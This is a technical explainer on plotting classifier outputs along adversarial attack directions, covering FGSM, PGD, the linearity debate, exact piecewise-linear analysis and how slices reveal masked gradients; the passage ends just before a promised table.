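# One-dimensional slices in adversarial robustness evaluation: what a plot along one attack direction shows and what it misses

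## What a slice along an attack direction is and how it is drawn

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, functions with many internal settings (weights) that a training procedure adjusts using labelled examples. A network can label nearly every photograph in a test set correctly and still mislabel copies whose pixels differ too slightly for a viewer to notice. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial example and the procedure that finds it an adversarial attack. A model is adversarially robust to the extent that it keeps its correct answers under attack.

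An attack on an image also yields a direction, the list of pixel changes that turns the original into the adversarial example. A researcher can move the image along that direction in small steps, run the classifier at each step and plot the output against the distance moved. The curve is a one-dimensional slice through the model. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) plotted a network's output this way in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and papers on new defences still include slices, or surfaces built from two directions, alongside their accuracy tables.

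Some researchers think a slice shows why models are vulnerable, because one can see the score of a wrong class overtake that of the right one. Others use slices to check the attack, since an oddly shaped curve can mean that the attack went wrong and the model is less robust than its results suggest. Sceptics argue that an image can change in thousands of independent directions, so a curve along one of them leaves out most of what determines robustness.

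### Scores, confidence and margin

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers x, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three channels, so x contains 3,072 numbers. From x, the classifier computes a raw score for each class j, called the logit z_j, and predicts the class with the highest logit.

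Logits have no fixed scale. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

p_j is usually called the model's confidence in class j, although the formula does not guarantee that it matches how often the model is right. The cross-entropy loss is L = −log p_y, where y is the correct class. It is near zero when the model is confident in the correct class and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. An attacker changes the image to raise the same loss that training lowers by changing the weights.

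The margin compares the correct class with its strongest rival:

g = z_y − max over j≠y of z_j

The margin is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) plots the margin and takes its zero line as the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the prediction changes. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs where their logits are equal. The two definitions agree wherever the correct class is one of the pair and no third class scores higher.

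### Distance, budget and the slice

A norm measures the size of a change δ to an image as a single number. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the image. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one of those numbers. The same change can have very different sizes under the two norms. If every number in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, the ℓ∞ size is 0.031 and the ℓ2 size is 1.74.

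A robustness test fixes a norm and a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under a stated attack within that budget.

Now take a test image x and a direction d of unit length in the chosen norm. The slice is the model's output at the points

x(t) = x + t·d

where t is the distance moved. Along it the margin becomes a function of one variable, g(t), which starts above zero if the model labels x correctly. The crossing distance t*(d) is the smallest t at which g(t) reaches zero. The robust radius is the smallest crossing distance over all directions, r = min over d of t*(d).

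Suppose a linear model's margin at x is 2 and falls by 4 per unit of ℓ2 distance in the steepest direction. The slice in that direction crosses zero at t = 0.5, which is the robust radius. In a direction 60° away, the margin falls half as fast, so the slice crosses zero at t = 1, twice the robust radius. In a perpendicular direction, the margin stays constant and the slice never crosses zero.

No formula gives the minimum distance over all directions for a deep network, so an attack has to search for it. The distance to any adversarial example the attack finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) states as an inequality. The paper recommends a robustness–perturbation curve, which gives robust accuracy at every value of ε. This curve can look much like a slice, with a falling line over an axis of perturbation size,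 but each of its points is a count over a whole dataset of images, and the shortest perturbation that the attacks found for any one image may point in any direction.

### FGSM, PGD and the bent path

Two attacks supply most of the directions. Both use the gradient ∇L, which here lists how fast the loss rises as each number in the image grows. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, takes a single step:

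x_adv = x + ε·sgn(∇L(x, y))

Sgn keeps only the sign, so every pixel goes up or down by the full ε. If the loss were linear in the image, no other change with ℓ∞ norm at most ε could raise the loss more.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, with k counting the steps and α as the step size,

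x_(k+1) = Π[ x_k + α·sgn(∇L(x_k, y)) ]

The projection Π brings the result back inside the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, it sets any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε to the nearest allowed value. Implementations also keep pixel values between 0 and 1.

An FGSM attack therefore moves in a straight line, whereas a PGD attack turns whenever a gradient changes sign or a pixel hits its limit. For example, consider a two-pixel image at (0.50, 0.50), with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.05, where the gradient signs are (+, +) at the first step and (+, −) at the next two. The attack goes to (0.55, 0.55), then to (0.60, 0.50), then to (0.65, 0.45), which the projection moves back to (0.60, 0.45). A slice towards that end point passes through (0.55, 0.475), where the attack never ran the model.

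Measurements on real networks suggest that the bend is often large. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) computed the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations of the same image, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the mean cosine was 0.06 for an undefended ResNet-18, a common network design, and 0.72 for one adversarially trained with PGD, meaning that it was trained on adversarial examples made against it as it learned. Doubling the budget lowered the means to 0.03 and 0.58. The preprint still contains drafting notes, so its exact values may be unreliable, but the trend fits the observation by Mądry and colleagues that larger perturbations correlate less with the gradient at the original image. They also found adversarial perturbations that point partly against that gradient.

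The gradient also changes direction during attacks on adversarially trained models. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD attacks on a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. At the first step, the cosine between successive gradients averaged 0.758 for a model trained with ε = 0.1 but only 0.198 for one trained with ε = 0.2. Each attack began at a random point within the budget, as is common with PGD, so the recorded path did not start at the original image.

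Every input on the straight segment between x and a PGD end point is a valid image that the attacker could have used, because the ℓ∞ budget and the range of valid pixels are both boxes, and a straight segment between two points of a box stays inside it. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) chooses training examples of moderate difficulty from this segment, and assumes that the model's error tends to grow from the clean image to the PGD result. The assumption is plausible, since the attack pushed the end point towards error, but PGD does not guarantee that it holds at the points in between.

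### Drawing the plot

A slice starts at a test image that the model labels correctly, because otherwise the margin is negative at t = 0 and there is no crossing to find. Paiton and colleagues used 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten per class, all of which their networks classified correctly. Because a single image can easily be chosen for its striking curve, the caption should include the selection rule.

The direction may be the sign vector of FGSM, the gradient itself, or the difference between a PGD result and the original. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal and colleagues (2020) used the worst perturbation found by a 40-step PGD attack as one axis and a random direction as the other. A PGD direction depends on the random start. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack many times on the same image and found that the end points lay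 at angles close to 90° to one another. A random direction alone is a useful control. In the plots by Yu and colleagues, the boundary was far away in a random direction but could lie within one step of the 255-step pixel scale in attack directions.

The direction then needs a standard length. Dividing δ by its ℓ2 norm makes t an ℓ2 distance, and dividing by its ℓ∞ norm makes t directly comparable with an ℓ∞ budget. Published plots use different units for t. In *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, one unit is a whole FGSM step, which is 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10 but 3/255 on a set of tissue images. In other papers, t = 1 marks the end point of the attack, however far that is from the original image. Confusing these units can make a comparison badly wrong. On a CIFAR-10 image, a move of ℓ2 length 8/255 is about 55 times shorter in ℓ2 norm than an FGSM step with ε = 8/255.

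The range and spacing of the sampled points determine which features can appear in a plot. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) evaluates the loss on a 50 × 50 grid that runs from 0 to 8/255 along the gradient and along a random direction. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) extends the range to negative steps, from −8/255 to 8/255. Fifty points over eight pixel steps are closer together than an ordinary image file can store, because the file rounds each value to a whole step. Along the FGSM direction, only nine of the inputs from 0 to 8/255 could be saved unchanged. The fine grid is still useful because it can show features close to the original image. *SORA* shows networks, damaged by a breakdown of fast adversarial training, whose loss has a bump there and flattens further out. Checking the loss only at the end of the FGSM step would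 miss the bump.

Paiton and colleagues use binary search to locate the crossing more exactly. The search starts with a segment of the slice where the prediction is correct at one end and wrong at the other. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half in which the prediction changes, and repeats. This always converges on a crossing, but if the slice crosses the boundary several times, that crossing may not be the nearest, so a coarse scan should come first.

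The vertical axis can show confidence, a logit, the margin or the loss. With only two classes the first and the last of these follow directly from the margin, which makes the distortion easy to see:

| Margin | Confidence in the correct class | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.01 |
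| −10 | 0.00005 | 10.00 |

When the margin falls steadily from 10 to −10, the confidence curve has a long flat top, a steep drop and a long flat floor. The loss stays almost flat until the boundary is near and then climbs at an even rate. Yu and colleagues prefer to plot the margin because loss plots have large blank areas where the loss is low and no fixed height that marks the boundary. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) argues that once confidence is close to one, it hides how far an attack has pushed the scores. Logits are not compressed in this way, but a single logit does not show whether the attack has crossed the boundary, because the prediction depends on the difference between two logits. With more than two classes, the correct class can still win with a confidence below 0.5, so the 50% line does not reliably mark the boundary.

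*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) records both the model's confidence in the true label and its confidence in whichever class it predicts. Confidence in the true label falls as the slice crosses the decision boundary. Confidence in the predicted class dips there and can rise again on the far side, where the model assigns high confidence to a wrong class. The paper averages over the whole test set at each ε. FGSM computes its gradient at the original image whatever the budget, so raising ε moves each image along its own slice. But averaging many abrupt drops at different distances produces a gentle slope that may not match any single image's curve. Gomes draws the individual curves in pale lines behind the mean, so readers can see both.

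Pixel limits cause the most trouble, because a straight line eventually requires pixels darker than black or brighter than white. *Case Study* (2017), on networks that grade diabetic eye disease, resets such values to the nearest end of the 0–255 range, a common practice called clipping. Clipping bends the line, because a pixel that reaches its limit stops changing while the others continue. The inputs then no longer lie on x + t·d, and their ℓ2 distance from x is less than t. The alternative is to end the plot at the last valid point, which can be very close to x. The handwritten digits of the MNIST set, for example, are almost purely black and white, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy note, and an FGSM step immediately pushes some of those pixels out of range. Paiton and colleagues kept only crossings within the pixel limits. They report that these covered at least 40% of the directions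 they sampled for a normally trained network and at least 60% for an adversarially trained one, so their distance figures may leave out a large part of the sample.

The line leaves the perturbation budget long before pixel values reach the limits of their valid range. If d has unit ℓ∞ length, this happens at t = ε, and a vertical mark there helps the reader. Points to the right of the mark are changes that the attacker in the test may not make, so a crossing there is not a failure under the stated threat, although it would be one under a large enough budget. Robust accuracy can drop sharply as the budget grows. Durgule's model trained with ε = 0.1 kept 72.98% robust accuracy at that budget and 8.35% at twice the budget.

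### Slices through the weights

Many robustness papers contain a similar-looking plot that changes the network's weights w along a direction u, so that the horizontal axis is α in w + α·u. The images are either held fixed or attacked again at each point. Both kinds of plot are called a "loss landscape", but a slice through input space shows how one trained model responds as an image changes, while a slice through weight space compares that model with others that have slightly different weights.

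Yu and colleagues drew surfaces in both weight space and input space for two networks of the same design, each with about 90% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 pixel steps, accuracy fell to 0.0% for the normally trained network and 44.71% for the robustly trained one. Their weight-space surfaces were both wide and flat, with no obvious difference. In input space, the normal network had a deep, narrow valley around the image, while the robust one had a broad basin. The comparison was made by eye on one pair of networks, but it shows that a network can have a flat weight-space surface and no robustness.

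Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, fault the earlier weight plots for reusing adversarial examples made against the unmoved model, which understates the loss once the weights change. They rerun PGD at every α instead. They also rescale the random direction to match the size of each filter in the network, because multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten can leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In plots drawn this way, flatter curves go with a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. One of their networks had 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images. A flatter curve does not guarantee higher robust accuracy on test images, however. Of the training methods they compared, early stopping gave the flattest curve but not the highest robust accuracy on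 test images.

*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) plots loss under a PGD attack along two random directions in weight space and takes the flatter region as a sign of higher robust accuracy. According to Wu, Xia and Wang's evidence, this inference also requires that the model was already robust on its training images. Because neither direction in the plot runs from an image to its adversarial example, the plot doesn't show a crossing distance as defined above.

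## The case that slices show why models are vulnerable

Networks tolerate a lot of random noise but fail after a much smaller change in a well-chosen direction. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues measured both effects on MNIST digits in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Two of their small networks misclassified every training image after targeted changes that averaged about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same networks made no errors on those images under random noise of 0.1 per pixel.

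Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. They described a network's output as a highly nonlinear function of its input and compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number but have zero total length. Tanay and Griffin (2016) describe such a classifier in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. It labels numbers as positive or negative, and it is right about irrational numbers and wrong about rational ones. A number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier passes any random test even though it makes mistakes arbitrarily close to every test point. A slice would show isolated wrong answers with correct ones on either side.

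*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* plots the logits of all ten digits as one MNIST image of a 4 moves forwards and backwards along its FGSM direction. The model is a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Along this slice, the logits form nearly straight segments. The network is right only near the original image, and its wrong answers are stable over a wide range of distances. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy concluded that adversarial examples fill contiguous stretches of the line and that the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches. They proposed that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas the earlier suspicion was that they are too nonlinear.

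### The linear argument

Suppose a model gives a class the score w·x, where w is a list of weights, one for each input. An attacker adds a change η and may alter each input by at most ε. The score changes by w·η. Each input contributes most to the change when it moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so the best attack is η = ε·sign(w). It raises the score by

w·η = ε·Σ|w_i| = εmn

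where n is the number of inputs and m is the mean size of a weight, ignoring sign. The limit ε on each input stays the same however large the image is, but the effect on the score grows with n.

An MNIST image has n = 784 pixels. With weights of size m = 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the attack shifts the score by εmn = 9.8. If the attacker chose the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions would cancel and the typical shift would be εm√n = 0.35. The attack shifts the score 28 times as far as random noise of the same size, which would explain why a network can withstand the noise but not the attack.

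The argument also implies that the margin of a two-class linear model falls in a straight line along the attack direction. Let w be the weights of the wrong class minus those of the correct class. The margin is g(t) = g(0) − mn·t, and the crossing distance in ℓ∞ norm is t* = g(0)/(mn).

Many parts of a deep network are nearly linear, though the network as a whole is not. A ReLU, the most common kind of unit, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy point out that engineers choose such units because they are easy to train, and tune curved units to work mostly in their nearly linear range for the same reason. In their view, the near-linearity that makes networks easy to train also makes them vulnerable. Goodfellow's 2016 lecture slides, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, include a plot of logits under the heading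 "Nearly Linear Responses in Practice".

### Evidence from MNIST

FGSM also tests this account. Its single step relies on the loss being nearly linear, so it should often fail on a strongly nonlinear model. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy ran it on the MNIST test set with ε = 0.25, a large value they justified partly by noting that people can still read the altered digits.

| Model | Error under FGSM | Mean confidence |
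|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layer | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network with no hidden layer | 55.4% | 1.2% on mistakes |

A radial basis function (RBF) network stores a centre for each class and gives high confidence only to inputs near it. Its confidence falls as an attack moves the image away from that centre, whereas a linear score can keep rising. The RBF network's mean confidence on unaltered test images was 60.6%. The contrast fits the linear account of vulnerability, although the RBF network still got more than half of the attacked images wrong. It also generalises poorly, and the deeper versions that resisted attack had high error on their training data. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of linearity, because the models differ in other ways too.

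Two further experiments bear on the claim that the direction of a change is what matters. Training a maxout network on images with random changes of ±0.25 per pixel barely helped, leaving its error under FGSM at 86.2%. Training the same kind of network on FGSM examples reduced that error to 17.9%. Random changes have an expected effect of zero on any linear score, so if the linear argument is right, training on them should do little to protect a network against the attack.

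The other experiment concerned transfer, the tendency of an example made against one model to fool another. If different networks all resemble the linear classifier fitted to the same data, they should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made adversarial examples against a maxout network and tested them on a softmax classifier and an RBF network, both simpler models. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they predicted the same digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF and maxout networks, the figure was 54.3%. The researchers acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

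The drop to 17.9% also limits what the linear account can explain. The retrained network has the same kind of nearly linear units but resists most FGSM attacks, so these units alone do not make a network vulnerable. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy similarly argue that a network with a hidden layer can hold its output constant around each training image, which a purely linear model cannot do, but that ordinary training does not require it to.

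### The directions that carry the classification

One image of a 4 is weak evidence for a general theory. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, drew slices for whole datasets, along directions that many images share. For each target class, they took images that the network assigned to other classes and moved them to the boundary with the target class using DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the boundary by a flat surface and steps towards it. At each boundary point, they measured how sharply the boundary curves in every direction. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so its exact curvature is zero or undefined everywhere, and they therefore estimated the curvature of a smooth approximation. They averaged these measurements over the images and extracted a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by curvature.

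They then varied how much of each direction's pattern an image contained and plotted the logit, or score, of each class. The target class's score rose above all the others along the most positively curved directions, fell behind them along the most negatively curved ones, and hardly moved along the flattest. On CIFAR-10, adding or subtracting one pattern of faint gashes changed the network's classification from bird to frog. The curves typically kept rising or kept falling over long ranges on either side of zero. Their shape changed little from one image to another, apart from a shift up or down.

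A pattern works as a feature of the class if the network responds to it in the same way whatever else the image shows. To test how much the network depends on these features, Jetley and colleagues projected images onto small sets of directions, deleting everything else in the image, and measured accuracy. A relatively small number of curved directions was often enough to recover most of the accuracy on both training and test images. The same number of flat directions recovered much less.

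Jetley and colleagues also measured how much of each attack lay within these sets. DeepFool, FGSM and universal perturbations (single patterns that fool a network on many images) lay largely in the directions that carried the classification. When they confined DeepFool to a chosen set of directions, it needed larger changes to fool the network if those directions contributed little to classification. The network is thus most vulnerable in the directions it uses to classify images correctly.

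This matters in practice for defences that discard part of the image. Jetley and colleagues shrank images for AlexNet, an early network for ImageNet photographs, from 227 to 100 pixels a side and then enlarged them again. Existing DeepFool perturbations changed the prediction for 41.65% of these images instead of all of them, while accuracy on clean images fell from 57.75% to 48.10%. Making the perturbations ten times larger, though still small relative to the images, raised the share of changed predictions to 88.30%. An attacker who knew about the shrinking could do better still by attacking the directions that shrinking preserves.

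These results are the best support for the explanatory view, because they tie the shape of many slices to how networks classify ordinary images. But they fit poorly with the linear explanation. Except on MNIST, the curves were nearly symmetric about zero, so adding a pattern had much the same effect as subtracting it, whereas on a sloped straight line the two would have opposite effects. Jetley and colleagues link the symmetry to contrast, since a bird is a bird whether it is dark against a light sky or light against a dark one. MNIST images always have the same contrast, and the original slice also came from MNIST.

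### Splitting a line into its linear pieces

Neither set of plots shows how straight a slice is between the sampled points, but for many networks this can be calculated exactly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents ExactLine, an algorithm that splits the segment between two inputs, Q and R, into pieces on which the network is exactly linear. It works for networks built from ReLUs and other piecewise-linear parts.

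A ReLU changes its behaviour only when its input passes through zero. Along a segment, the input to each ReLU in the first layer changes at a constant rate. If it is Q_i at one end and R_i at the other, it reaches zero at the fraction

α_i = −Q_i / (R_i − Q_i)

of the way along. Fractions between 0 and 1 mark breakpoints, and the network's first layer is linear between them. Within each piece, the inputs to the next layer again change at a constant rate, so the algorithm applies the same formula there and maps any new breakpoints back onto the original segment. It continues in this way to the last layer.

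Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a two-unit network that takes a loan applicant's age and income. Between a 20-year-old earning $30,000 and a 30-year-old earning $50,000, the input to one ReLU rises from −1 to 2 and reaches zero a third of the way along. The input to the other falls from 4 to −2 and reaches zero two thirds of the way along. The slice therefore has three straight pieces. For a network with l layers of d ReLUs, the number of pieces could in principle grow as fast as d^l, but most ReLUs don't switch along a given segment. The calculation often takes seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

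The logits are linear on each piece, so solving one linear equation per rival class finds every crossing, whereas ordinary sampling can miss some. On a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions, ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a "weak left" region. A sampled plot of the same line had missed that stretch. A sampled slice of an image classifier could miss a narrow pocket of another class in the same way.

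Sotoudeh and Thakur then tested the linear explanation. They drew lines from test images to FGSM examples and counted the linear pieces per unit of distance, then did the same in random directions for comparison. If an image and its adversarial example lay on a single linear piece, the count between them would be one. They found many pieces, usually more in the FGSM direction than in a random one. For normally trained networks, the median ratio of FGSM to random counts was 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false.

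That test is stricter than the explanation requires. The original paper described its own slice as piecewise linear, and a curve with hundreds of slight bends can still be almost straight. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised this and also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients on the pieces along the path. The average error was more than 250%, far too large for the gradient at the start to describe the whole path.

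This is stronger evidence, but it concerns the full gradient, and the slope of a slice depends only on the part of the gradient that points along the line. If a gradient changes from (1, 0) to (1, 2.5), the change is 250% of its original length, but the slope along the first axis stays the same. An image has thousands of axes along which such changes can occur. A large gradient error therefore shows that the network is not linear in every direction around the image, but a slice could still be fairly straight. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses a more direct measure, the sum of the true-class logit's squared departures from linear behaviour along the FGSM direction.

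### From a contiguous stretch to a cause

In the original slice, one network misclassified one image over long stretches of the FGSM line, at the plot's resolution. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples exist only as isolated points. The slice doesn't show that the misclassified region is broad in other directions, because establishing that would take measurements along many of them.

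A single unbroken stretch of correct answers along a slice also doesn't imply that the model is linear. A linear classifier must produce this pattern, because its margin along any line is the smallest of several straight lines, one for each rival class. But a nonlinear model can produce it too, since a margin that keeps falling crosses zero only once, however much it curves. The case for near-linearity as the main cause of vulnerability therefore has to rest on the straightness of the logits, the success of FGSM and the pattern of transfer.

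Tanay and Griffin object to the theory itself. The attack's effect on the score grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score of the unaltered image, provided that weights and pixels keep the same distributions. The numerator and denominator of the crossing distance t* = g(0)/(mn) therefore grow together, and the distance stays the same. They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gives about 50 times as many inputs, and training a linear classifier at each size. To fool the classifier on 99% of test digits, they needed perturbations of ℓ2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra inputs did not make the classifier easier to fool.

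A defender of the linear argument can answer that enlarging an image mostly repeats information, so the new pixels reinforce the original score. When additional inputs carry unrelated signals, their contributions to the score partly cancel while the attacker's changes all add up, so the attacker gains. Even so, the objection shows that εmn can't predict how easy a model is to fool unless the starting margin is also known.

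Their next example is a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The images have 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise on the left and a right half that is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise. An attacker can reach its boundary only by turning the right half grey, and a person would not know how to label that image either. This refutes the claim by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples, but not their weaker claim that a linear model can have them.

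Tanay and Griffin also doubt that linear models and deep networks fail in the same way. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are visible and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, are too faint to see and look like noise. Tanay and Griffin propose instead that a boundary can tilt until it lies very close to the data. If the images barely vary in some direction, a classifier can give that direction a large weight without losing accuracy, and a small step along it crosses the boundary. A slice cannot distinguish this account from the linear one, because a tilted flat boundary also produces a straight line that soon reaches zero.

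More recently, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argued that the linear theory struggles to explain why attacks with many steps, such as PGD, do better than FGSM. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so both attacks would end at the same point. But on the undefended network that Gomes tested, PGD's and FGSM's perturbations were on average nearly at right angles, so the linear account fails to describe that network over the whole budget. It can still explain why one step so often succeeds, because the step only has to cross the boundary, not find the worst point inside the budget.

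Recent papers still treat linearity as part of the explanation. Durgule cites it as a proposed primary factor, while *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists it as one of several factors and adds that experiments suggest networks are linear only locally. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives it a narrower role. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so changing one feature disturbs others. On this account, near-linearity lets an attacker use the gradient to find a harmful direction, and the arrangement of the overlapping features determines which directions are harmful. A slice along one of these directions would show how quickly the scores change, but not the overlap that causes the change.

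## The case that slices show whether an attack has worked properly

Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model. If a network still labels 60% of test images correctly under PGD, either those images have no adversarial examples within the budget or PGD failed to find them. The figure is the same in both cases, so researchers who re-test defences often use slices to check the evaluation rather than to explain the model.

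A single slice can prove that an attack missed an adversarial example, if the curve crosses the decision boundary at a valid image within the budget and the evaluation counted the test image as robust. A slice with no such crossing doesn't prove that the attack worked, because adversarial examples may lie off the line. Researchers usually look at the shape of the curve, which shows whether the gradient at the test image is a good guide to where the loss rises further out. This matters because FGSM and PGD both follow gradients. If the gradient is a poor guide and adversarial examples exist nearby, the model has masked gradients.

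### How masked gradients appear on a slice

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes defences whose gradients vanish or explode, are shattered, or vary at random, and explains how attackers can get round each problem.

A vanishing gradient is too small for an attack to use. It can arise when a defence runs a network many times, feeding each output into the next run, because the chain behaves like one extremely deep network. On a slice, the loss is flat around the test image. Athalye and colleagues avoid differentiating through the chain by using a change of variables. They write the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the defence leaves unchanged, and search over z instead of x.

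Rounding in the computer's arithmetic can produce a plateau too. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found this in networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. With two classes and a margin g, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−g)), and its slope with respect to the margin is

dL/dg = −1 / (1 + exp(g))

For one image, the logits were 49.218 and −48.582, which gives a margin of 97.8 and a slope of about −3 × 10^−43, which 32-bit arithmetic turned into zero. A similar image with a margin of 36.6 had a slope of about −10^−16, which the computer could still represent. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny slope works as well as a large one, but a slope of exactly zero gives it no direction to step in. Plotting the margin as well as the loss distinguishes this kind of plateau from one where the network's scores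 hardly change.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because the defence includes an operation without a useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. Along a slice, the loss stays constant until some pixel reaches the next level, and then it jumps. The gradient is zero on every step of this staircase, even if the staircase climbs steeply. Athalye and colleagues also count numerical errors as shattering, although the errors in the ballot networks produce a plateau. Athalye and colleagues' remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real defence to compute the output but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence returns almost the same image it received, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the defence made no change.

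Other defences add fresh random noise to the image or the network on every run. Two slices along the same line then give two different curves. A slice with new noise at every point looks jagged even if the curve for any one draw of the noise is smooth, so it is worth drawing the slice again with the noise held fixed. The matching attack technique, expectation over transformation (EoT), averages the gradient over many draws. If t is a random transformation of the image and f is the classifier, then

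∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

so the attack follows the average output instead of one noisy version of it.

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven had masked gradients. The new attacks cut accuracy to 9% or less for six of those and to 55% for the seventh. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training showed no sign of masking and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

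### Masking that a network learns

Training can mask a network's gradients without anyone intending it, whereas designers add rounding or noise deliberately. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied an Inception v3 network for ImageNet photographs that had been adversarially trained with a one-step attack similar to FGSM. This training rewards a low loss at the point the single step reaches. The loss there can be low because the network resists every change within the budget, or because the loss surface curves close to each training image so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction.

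Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss as a surface along two axes. One was the sign of the network's own gradient, and the other was a perpendicular direction taken from a second Inception network, whose adversarial examples also fooled the first. The loss curved sharply close to the image, and the gradient there poorly predicted the rest of the surface. The second axis matters because a line along the network's own gradient cannot show that the loss is higher in a direction the gradient misses.

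Their measurements agree with the plot. The average cosine between one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 for an ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network had larger gradients, with an average norm of 0.17 against 0.10, so its loss had not flattened out. One-step attacks that used its own gradients caused errors on 26.6% of images, whereas perturbations made on an undefended Inception v4, without any access to the network, caused errors on 36.3%.

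To escape the curved region, they took a small random step before computing the gradient:

x′ = x + α·sgn(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α)·sgn(∇L(x′, y))

This attack keeps the total change within ε and did better than FGSM with the same budget, even on networks without adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) infers from this that the loss is generally less smooth close to the data. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) uses loss surfaces to show that FGSM raises the loss about as much as PGD does early in one-step training, and that the sharp curvature appears later. Networks trained with PGD do not develop it.

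### Warning signs in the accuracy figures

Athalye and colleagues list a transferred attack beating a direct one as a warning sign. It is also suspicious if a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. Attack success should also rise with the budget and reach 100% when the budget is unlimited, since the attacker can then replace the whole image. These checks need no plot and cover the whole test set, whereas a slice covers one image.

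The ballot networks failed the last two checks. Mahmood and colleagues trained one ResNet-20 on clearly blank or filled bubbles and another on a larger set that included ambiguous marks. They attacked them with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, and increased the budget from 4/255 to 255/255. The table gives robust accuracy, first for attacks using the cross-entropy loss and then for attacks using the difference between the two logits.

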